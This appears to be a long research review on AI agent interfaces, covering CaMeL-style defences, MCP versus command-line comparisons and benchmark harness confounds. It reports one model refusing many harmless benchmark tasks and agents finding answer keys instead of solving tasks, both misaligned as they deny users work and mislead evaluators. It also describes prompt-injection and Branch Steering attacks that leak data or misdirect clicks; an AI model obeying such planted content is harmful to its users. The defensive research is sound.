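*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's labelling misses some information flows. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value. If a secret determines whether the program skips an assignment, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret while still labelled public. Schneider's result on monitors and information flow predicts this kind of problem. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the interpreter does not track. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

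An outside attacker does not write the program, so exploiting either hole probably requires the planner to produce a suitable pattern. Still, CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and gave machine-checked proofs of the language's information-flow guarantees. They tested the agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks that tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

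Connecting several protected agents creates a further gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three CaMeL agents send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One coordinated the work, one queried a database and one sent notifications. The database contained a planted instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The instruction did not change the programs that the coordinator and the database agent ran. But the coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction in it, into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a user's request and added the email. The data leaked even though each agent followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, passes outside data between agents separately from the instructions, so that no planner reads it.

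### How many tasks the agent still completes

To measure the cost, Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent delegates to specialised ones. The change made little difference to unprotected models, which completed 71.7% of tasks on average against 71.0% on the original. These are the shares of tasks completed with no attack present:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
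|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. On the other 45, either version of CaMeL lowered its success rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

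In return, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark the defense had drawbacks and no benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still get through, which matters because a guarantee is most useful against attacks that no benchmark includes yet.

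The evidence is mixed on whether the performance loss from these designs shrinks as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 5.4 percentage points, but it lowered Fable 5's by 21.4 points, a larger drop than the older GPT-4.1 had.

The table also understates how much full protection reduces task success, because these runs used no policies. Without policies, the agent is protected against new actions but not against a changed recipient address. Garby and colleagues report that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the AgentDojo banking tasks.

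Other groups found a similar trade-off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL's released code stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Among ten defences that Ma and colleagues compared, CaMeL was the most effective overall and reduced task completion the most on four of five models. SecureClaw is a rival system, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, co-written by CaMeL author Ilia Shumailov, also reports the trade-off.

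### Planning before observing

Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the lost tasks to the planner committing to a program before it has seen any data. An ordinary agent that opens the order file and finds last year's prices can decide to look for a newer version, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if the planner wrote that branch in advance. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output beforehand, so the researchers added the format to every tool description.

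Mistakes can also pass unnoticed. In several runs, an agent could not find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for close dates or a similar machine instead. The coordinating agent's program kept running because its planner had finished before the answer arrived.

The design therefore requires the model to work out the possible results beforehand and write code for each, much as a programmer does. In the usual loop, the model can try something, look at the result and adjust its approach. Weaker models may be worse at planning ahead, which would fit the steep losses of GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models.

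Planning in advance is harder than AgentDojo results suggest. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn's own benchmark require this, and they average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on the new benchmark. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. An agent that can't take new steps from outside text has to ignore these along with malicious instructions, unless its planner anticipated them.

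Better planning can recover some of this loss, but not all of it. Ma and colleagues discuss an AgentDojo request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The user wants outside text to determine the agent's actions, which control-flow integrity forbids. An agent with this design can complete only the tasks that its planner guessed the list might contain.

Fixing the program in advance lets software inspect it before it runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a model with a finite number of states and checks rules against every path through it. A rule might require that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually closed, which Schneider's monitors cannot enforce. If a path breaks the rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. Revising is safe because the description comes from the planner's own program,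 not from outside text. The check covers only what the program contains, so a tool may still fail when it runs. The simplified treatment of loops can also reject some safe programs.

### CaMeL on a screen

Planning in advance is hardest on a graphical interface, where the next click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) prevented the planner from seeing the screen and told it to write a program with branches for the cases it could foresee. At each step, a vision model describes the screen, and a separate model call answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter takes the matching branch and clicks at coordinates the vision model supplied.

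The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. (Together with 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default, they make up the 37.7% of the benchmark that the unprotected agent solved.) The protected system solved 62 of the 109 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt. Reaching 57% in practice would require some way to pick the successful plan, because a failed attempt on a real computer might already have sent an email or deleted a file.

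The reported gain of up to 19% for small open models needs similar care. UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved 24.4% of OSWorld alone and 29.0% as the vision model in the protected system, which had three attempts and a separate planner. On the first attempt, the protected system solved about 22%. Success depended mainly on how well the planner anticipated what could happen, and the choice of vision model mattered little. On a set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models finished within 3.3 percentage points of each other over five attempts.

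Fides, a related design from Microsoft, calls the planner again at every step but hides the tools' outputs from it. When adapted to work from the screen, Fides solved about as many of those 60 tasks as CaMeL. However, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

When an agent works from a screen, an attacker still cannot add steps to its plan but can make the vision model choose the wrong step or click in the wrong place. Foerster and colleagues call this Branch Steering. Browser plans routinely include a step that dismisses cookie notices. In one attack, an advertisement imitated such a notice and led the agent to the attacker's website. In another, subtle changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model return the wrong coordinates. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped some of the fake notices but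 not all. Having a second model verify each click did not stop the pixel attack, even at a setting so strict that it raised many false alarms.

Policies do little to prevent these attacks, because the interpreter can check the recipient in a `send_email` call but can't check what a click at given coordinates will do.

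## Controlled experiments: the same tasks through different interfaces

CaMeL requires a model to plan a whole task in advance. Ordinary interfaces also affect what a model has to work out for itself. To measure this, researchers give the same model the same tasks through different interfaces and compare success rates, costs and errors. They can only infer from these results which kinds of reasoning an interface makes harder.

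### Commands designed for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) tested whether a language model repairs software better with commands designed for it than with an ordinary Linux shell. The main comparison used GPT-4 Turbo and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from real Python projects. A bug counted as fixed if all the tests for it passed.

In a plain shell, the model could edit a file either by rewriting the whole file, even to change a few lines, or by using sed, a search-and-replace program that is awkward for edits of several lines. Neither method displays the result. SWE-agent added an edit command that replaces a range of lines and then shows the new text. A linter checks each edit for code errors. If an edit introduces a serious error, the harness discards the edit and shows the model what went wrong.

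Other additions limit how much the model reads. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. A search with more than 50 results returns only a message advising a narrower search. The harness also shortens all but the last five outputs to a single line each. The agent can still run ordinary shell commands.

With these aids GPT-4 Turbo fixed 54 of the 300 bugs (18.0%), compared with 33 (11.0%) through the plain shell. Yang and colleagues also report a larger gain of 10.7 percentage points, but that compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had not seen a worked example. When neither had one, the scores were 16.3% and 7.3%. They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

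| Change to SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No linter check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of outputs kept | 15.0% |

A difference of three points is only nine bugs, so the smaller effects are uncertain. The edit command clearly mattered most. Failed edits tended to lead to more failed edits. The model had a 90.5% chance of eventually getting an edit right at the outset, but a 57.2% chance after one failure.

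More surprisingly, the model did worse with a search command that stepped through matches one by one, as a programmer does in a text editor, than with no search command. It tended to look at every match, which could use up its budget or its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

Models have improved greatly since then, and some of these aids now look unnecessary. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran seven harnesses on one task in an online code repository. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) and count the files in a folder. Two deliberately minimal harnesses, pi and Tau, completed every run using only command-line programs.

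This doesn't show that an edit command is useless today, because the task supplied the patch ready-made and the command-line approach still included a few file operations alongside the shell. Finding out would require repeating the 2024 experiment, part by part, with current models.

### Terminal agents and tool registries

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared three kinds of agent on 729 office tasks. The tasks ran on copies of ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (business administration). One agent used tools from publicly available MCP servers and another used a browser through Playwright. The third had a terminal and a file system, and wrote its own requests to each platform's application programming interface (API), through which other programs can operate it. These are the overall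 success rates, with the average cost per task:

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The agents with MCP tools failed largely because the tools they needed did not exist, so this result is weaker evidence against MCP than it first appears. When asked to order an iPad Pro, one agent found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. The terminal agent made formatting errors and sent requests to addresses that did not exist, but it tried others until the order went through.

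The number of tools did not reliably predict success. Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of tasks on ServiceNow with 83 tools, compared with 73.6% with a terminal. On ERPNext it had only seven tools, but these could create, read, update and delete any type of record, and it completed 55.6% of tasks, compared with 67.6% with a terminal. Bechard and colleagues therefore attribute the low scores to the registries they tested, not to the protocol.

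*GUI vs. CLI* found a similar gap in coverage. Its command-line agents used a library of prepared skills, and the best of them passed 48.2% of tasks, compared with 59.1% for the best agent that worked from the screen. After the researchers added missing skills, the command-line result rose to 69.3%, reversing the ranking. The task checker guided these additions, so part of the gain may be specific to the test.

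The missing tools also limit what an attacker could make the agent do. The terminal agent succeeded because it could try any request its credentials allowed, including ones nobody had listed for it. Much of its lead of roughly 35 to 40 points may therefore reflect greater access. The off-the-shelf software in this experiment happened to lack these tools, but a company might leave them out on purpose.

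### Why matched actions matter

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) points out that researchers usually introduce new tools as part of a complete agent, and often change what the agent can do and how it does it at the same time. A difference in scores could then come from either change.

If an agent scores low because it lacks a capability, the developer has to grant it more access, which increases the damage the agent could do. If the agent has the capability but uses it badly because of how the interface presents it, the developer can rewrite the descriptions or error messages without changing the agent's access.

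Comparisons of finished products change even more variables at once. Published estimates of how many more tokens MCP uses than command-line tools range from about 3 to 35 times, and each comes from a different harness and workload. Alier Forment and colleagues held the task fixed and compared MCP with command-line use inside the same harness. MCP still used anywhere from 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens as the command line. The choice of harness had a more consistent effect. Even when every harness used only the command line, the five that support MCP used 5 to 28 times as many tokens as pi and Tau. One small model completed the task in all seven harnesses, but its token use varied by a factor of 139. The experiment covers a single task, and most combinations with hosted models ran only once, so these ratios may not hold elsewhere.

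It also revealed two ways a comparison can go wrong unnoticed. One is that agents often ignored their assigned interface. To prevent this, the researchers attached no MCP server in the command-line runs and removed the shell's GitHub credentials in the MCP runs, so any attempt to switch would visibly fail. They also logged which tools each agent called.

The other problem was a configuration mistake in one harness that made the server reject every MCP call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, with a normal cost and no error in the record. The faulty setting was mentioned only in the agent's closing message. Before the correction, more than 40% of spending on MCP runs appeared to have produced no completed work. Afterwards the share was 12.9%, compared with 2.2% for the command line.

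### One set of actions, two formats

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, removed differences in capability altogether. Their method, Matched Interface Comparison and Analysis (MICA), starts from a list of the actions available at each step, such as moving to a place or clicking a button. Software then presents the same list either as MCP-style tools or as commands. To move to the greenhouse in one of the simulations, the model writes one of these:

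```
MCP:  {"name": "scienceworld__go_to",
       "arguments": {"destination": "greenhouse"}}

CLI:  bench scienceworld go-to --destination 'greenhouse'
```

Both decode to the same operation with the same argument. The same software then checks the action, translates it into the simulation's own language and carries it out. The initial state, task information, model settings and step limits are also the same.

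The tasks come from three text simulations: 134 household chores in ALFWorld, 100 purchases in a mock shop called WebShop, and 100 science exercises in ScienceWorld. ALFWorld scores are the percentage of tasks completed, while the other two give partial credit on a scale of 0 to 100. Each cell shows the CLI score followed by the MCP score:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
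| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Neither format was better overall. MCP scored higher in eight of the 18 pairs and CLI in ten. In 15 pairs the gap was at most 6.1 points, and with about 100 tasks per pair, some of those gaps may be due to chance.

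The main exception is Qwen3-14B, which scored 36.6 points lower with MCP than with CLI on ALFWorld but 4.9 points higher on WebShop. Without that ALFWorld result, MCP averages about half a point higher than CLI across the remaining 17 pairs. Model size doesn't explain the exception either, since the smaller Qwen3-4B scored twice as high as Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld with MCP.

An evaluator who tested Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld only through MCP would have concluded that it could do a fifth of the chores, when it could do more than half. An evaluator could also overestimate a model's ability. Qwen3-32B completed 85.1% of the chores through ALFWorld's original interface, more than through either of the matched formats.

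Invalid actions do not seem to explain the large gap, since 22.6% of Qwen3-14B's attempts on ALFWorld failed in each format. With MCP it made more calls per task, 57.1 compared with 46.9, and used about the same number of tokens per call. The gap probably comes from which valid actions it chose. On WebShop, the same model also chose different actions with MCP, clicking more and searching less, and it needed 9.6 calls per task instead of 14.2.

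Shi and colleagues then compared the two runs of each task step by step. They treated the runs as diverging at the first step where they differed in the action chosen, the kind of failure, the outcome or the recovery from an error. They ignored differences in spelling or punctuation if both runs took the same action. Of the 2,004 pairs of runs, 1,889 (94.3%) diverged, usually near the beginning and mostly because the model chose a different action.

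It is easy to read too much into that percentage. One different action puts the two runs in different situations, so a small initial effect can grow, but both runs can still succeed. In one ScienceWorld exercise, the two runs focused on different orange seeds, later made the same choice as each other, and both completed the task. It would also help to know how often runs diverge between two differently worded MCP versions, because any change to a prompt can alter what a model does next.

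### Swapping presentation, command form and feedback

An interface in MICA has three parts: presentation (how it describes the available actions), command form (how the model must write its choice), and feedback (how it returns results and errors). Each part can follow either the MCP or the CLI style, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. Two are the ordinary MCP and CLI interfaces, and the other six are mixtures, such as one that describes actions as MCP tools but has the model call them by writing commands.

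The researchers took 338 situations from the simulations and sampled each model's next action eight times under each of the eight combinations, giving $338 \times 8 \times 8 = 21{,}632$ responses. Every sample started from the same recorded situation, so earlier divergence between runs could not affect the result. To estimate the effect of one part, they averaged the difference between its MCP and CLI versions over the four combinations of the other two parts.

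Command form often had the largest effect on whether the model produced a readable action. For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, requiring commands instead of tool calls raised the share of unreadable responses from 1% to 87% when the actions were described in MCP style, and from 0% to 89% when they were described in CLI style. For Qwen3-4B on ScienceWorld, the average effect of command form was 72.9 points.

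These rates are not typical of complete runs. In Qwen3-32B's full ALFWorld runs through the CLI, only 5.7% of its attempts failed for any reason. The swap experiment used a selected set of situations and more random sampling. It therefore shows that some models are very sensitive to command form in some situations, but not how often such situations occur.

The effect of changing one part of an interface, such as the feedback, can depend heavily on the presentation and command form used with it. For Qwen3-14B on WebShop, the three-way interaction among these parts changed the share of readable actions that the simulation accepted by 37.8 points. Developers therefore can't assume that an error format that helps in one interface will help as much in another.

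### Repairing the form of an action

When a model chooses a sensible action but writes it incorrectly, a harness usually returns an error and lets the model try again. The model may then abandon the action instead of just correcting the mistake. Decoupled Action Realization and Targeted Repair (DART), a repair method by Shi and colleagues, separates the choice of action from how it is written.

After a failure, DART asks the model to state one action in a neutral format, giving only the operation and its arguments. Ordinary software checks that the action is currently possible and then locks it so that it can't change. The model must then write exactly that action as a tool call or a command. If it gets the form wrong again, it has one chance to correct the form without changing the action. If that also fails, the usual retry rules apply.

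The researchers tested DART only on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Scores rose in all six settings:

| Simulation | Gain with CLI | Gain with MCP | Change in tokens per task with MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +1.5 | +9.0 | −27,100 |
| WebShop | +0.8 | +4.4 | −11,200 |
| ScienceWorld | +6.7 | +5.3 | −4,300 |

With CLI, the cost fell slightly on ALFWorld and rose on the other two.

It is less clear why DART works. The last stage, in which the model corrects the form of a fixed action, ran only four times and succeeded three times. In most cases, the model wrote the action correctly right after restating it. DART also lets the model choose a new action after the failure, and its instructions tell the model that the failed text does not establish what it originally meant to do. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting the model choose again rather than from preserving a good choice.

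The WebShop figures support this doubt. In the main experiment, only 0.4% of Gemini's MCP calls failed. At about eight calls per task, that is three or four failures over 100 tasks, and repairing so few could hardly raise the average score by 4.4 points. Part of the gain may come from DART's ability to intervene when an action does not produce the intended progress, and part may be chance.

MICA's findings are also limited by the models it tested. Four of the six are versions of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none is among the strongest models of 2026. Scores for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which did best overall, differed by less than four points between formats in every simulation. Stronger models might be less sensitive to format, but one model is weak evidence, and its ALFWorld scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference.

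The simulated command line also leaves out most of what makes a real shell useful. A model can't combine programs, write a script or install a tool, because each command stands for one listed action. And because the `bench` command is invented, the model hasn't seen thousands of examples of it in training, as it has for common Unix programs. These limits are necessary for a fair comparison of formats, but they mean MICA can't show whether agents work better through a real shell or real MCP tools.

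### Screen and API with the same operations

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) made a similar comparison between screens and APIs in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They entered an agent in four research competitions. Two involve navigating a building, and two involve marking objects in 3D scans or videos. For each competition, they wrote a program with on-screen controls. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, operated these programs with a mouse and keyboard.

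They then gave the agent the same operations through a text API and tested both versions on a subset of each competition's validation tasks. The model and the task information were the same within each pair:

| Competition | What the agent does | API | Screen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | Follows a description to a destination | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav | Finds a destination with the help of a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
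| OpenSUN3D | Marks parts of objects in 3D scans | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Marks described objects in videos | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The scores are all within four points of each other, and the screen came out ahead in two competitions. Aggarwal and Welleck do not report how many tasks each subset contained or any margins of error, so the small differences are weak evidence of which interface is better. Working through a screen did not lower scores much, which is the more useful finding.

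Using the screen may compare less well with using an API in ordinary software. The researchers designed these programs for the agent, with features such as numbered exits and keyboard shortcuts for movement, whereas an old accounting program can have crowded menus and unexpected pop-up windows. The tasks are also visual, so the agent must interpret images even when it uses an API, which it would not need to do in a task about database records.

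Other work suggests that the gap has narrowed. Aggarwal and Welleck's earlier paper, *Programming with Pixels* (2025), tested screen-based agents on 15 kinds of software engineering work. It concluded that the agents could do a wide variety of these tasks but needed to make better use of the tools in a code editor. In their newer paper, Aggarwal and Welleck cite it as evidence that the advantage of having an API shrank from one generation of Claude models to the next. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, as finding that the strongest agents do at least as well through screens as through APIs.

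The office tasks of Bechard and colleagues gave similar results on success but not on cost. For three of the four models, the browser and terminal agents scored within 1.2 points of each other overall. The browser agents cost between 2.3 and 7.7 times as much per task. They could also read a page's text outline and run code in the page, so their results do not show what an agent can do from screenshots alone.

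If agents do equally well through either interface, developers can give more weight to how easily they can check the agent's actions, which favours named calls over clicks. The clerk's price task could then go through an API for the sake of control.

### What reasoning each interface requires

A model working from a screen has to find the right control, remember what its earlier actions changed and recognise when the task is complete. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) tested some of this knowledge with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions about 292 applications on six platforms. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, could usually tell what a button or menu was for. They had more trouble perceiving the system's state, predicting actions and verifying that a task was complete. In further experiments, this knowledge was closely linked to success on real tasks.

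That test used models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. Precise clicking seems to be less of an obstacle now. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, agents two years ago needed marks drawn over the screen or a separate model to find their target, while current ones write the coordinates as text. Keeping track of state may therefore be the bigger remaining problem. In the iPad task, for example, the browser agent reached the catalogue page but became confused by a page embedded inside it and never completed the order.

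With a shell, the model has to know which programs exist, combine them correctly and get the syntax exactly right. One of MICA's shopping tasks asked for men's dress shirts. The model put the search phrase in single quotation marks, and the command failed because the apostrophe in "men's" closed the quotation early. The model tried again with "mens". That run reached its step limit, while the MCP version of the task succeeded. The apostrophe may not have been the reason, since the runs also differed in later steps, but the MCP tool call could include the same phrase without escaping the apostrophe.

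A shell also leaves the model to find out whether an action worked, as GPT-4 Turbo's trouble with silent edits in 2024 suggests. The terminal agent in the iPad task had to work out from error messages that the punctuation of its request was wrong, then put the request in a temporary file to avoid the problem. That takes more reasoning than choosing a ready-made ordering tool, if one exists.

With named tools, the model has to select the right tool and supply its arguments. The tool descriptions sent with each request contain what it needs to know, whereas with a shell it relies on what it learned in training. The model therefore has less to remember but more to read. GitHub's official MCP server, which Alier Forment and colleagues used, offers 44 tools. The model also still has to get the format right. In one ALFWorld chore, Gemini chose the right tool for putting a mug in a coffee machine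 but wrote the arguments outside the field reserved for them, and the software rejected the call.

When no tool fits, the model also has to recognise that the task is impossible and report it. The agent that filed a support ticket for the iPad did not do this. An evaluator who sees only the failed order cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood the request or understood it but had no tool to carry it out.

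These experiments measured completed tasks, costs, invalid actions and answers to questions, so any conclusion about the model's reasoning is an interpretation of those results. MICA gives the most direct evidence because it separates the choice of an action from the way the model writes it. Most of the divergences in MICA began with a different choice of action, even though both formats offered the model the same choices. This complicates the simple view that commands test punctuation and tools test selection.

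## Benchmark results: how tools, internet access and scoring rules change a measured capability

In MICA, changing the format alone could change a model's score. Published benchmark scores can mislead even more, because the harness, tools, network access and budget usually vary along with the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper also cites gaps of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on a smaller benchmark, SWE-bench Verified Mini. By comparison, researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

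Scores can change even when the model and harness stay the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites an analysis by the company AI21 of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs. In those runs, each container's resources and the random seeds materially changed the pass rate.

A score measures the whole system, including its network access and budget. A low score through a narrow interface does not show that the model lacks the ability. The same caution applies to unsolved tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark involved in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. A high score is better evidence of ability, but the harness may supply part of that ability, or the agent may have found the answers instead of solving the tasks.

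### ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one of a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people new to the game. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%.

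In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores come from the Semi-Private set, games that ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests.

The harnesses differ in what they carry forward from one action to the next. Before each action, Astra reasons privately and then writes a visible reply. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes in its visible replies, so if Astra works out that a blue block opens a door but doesn't write this down, it has to discover it again. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. It condenses long conversations, a step called compaction.

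| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, but at equal effort the gap is still at least 35.9 points. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every effort level, costing $17,332 at maximum effort compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness. Effort hardly affected the Provider Adapter's score, and the small differences may be chance because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run.

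Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness can carry forward.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The higher Provider Adapter score is more useful for judging what Astra might do in a product, or how dangerous it could be, because anyone deploying the model can switch those features on.

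It is less clear which harness offers the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. But human players remember their reasoning between moves, which the model cannot do under the Standard harness. On the other hand, Astra could keep written notes in either harness, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

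Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its private reasoning and used compaction, and that it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness had been discarding the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its earlier moves as well as its reasoning. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest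 in the outcome, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark but allowing features available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. The comparison in the article's title is also flawed because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% comes from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which excludes public-set scores.

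Tests of custom harnesses show why Chollet makes this distinction. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and enter correct moves, so an inability to do either does not explain its 0.0% on the same game without the harness. But the successful strategy came partly from the harness designers and did not help on the other game.

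Adding tools doesn't guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists mostly unverified results on the public games, an adapted version of the agent harness OpenClaw scored 5.2% with memory and code execution. A harness built with as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3%.

### Answers within the agent's reach

Tools and network access can also raise a score by giving the agent the answers. Coding benchmarks often use a real project as it stood before someone fixed a bug. If the test folder includes the project's later version history, the fix is already in the sandbox. With internet access, the agent may find the fix on the project's public site or a solution someone posted. A model that recognises the benchmark can search for its answer key, as happened at Anthropic.

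Suppose an agent can solve a share $a$ of the tasks by itself. For a share $q$ of the tasks, the answer is within reach, and the agent finds and uses it with probability $f$ when it cannot solve the task. If the reachable answers are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, the measured score is

$$s = a + (1-a)\,q f$$

With $a = 40\%$, $q = 30\%$ and $f = 50\%$, the score is 49%. If the next model is no better at the tasks but always finds the available answers, it scores 58%. The nine-point gain would look like progress in software repair, even though only the ability to find answers had improved.

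Closing the network doesn't remove answers that the model learned in training. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the correct ARC colours for numbers, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. Familiarity with the format could make the private puzzles easier, though this evidence doesn't show that the model had memorised their answers.

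The harness can also reveal answers to the agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one of the official harnesses for τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, gives the agent worked examples that overlap the test set for airline tasks.

ARC Prize leaves web search off because an agent's searches could leak the private tasks to the web, where later models might learn them. It also requires model companies to agree not to retain the data.

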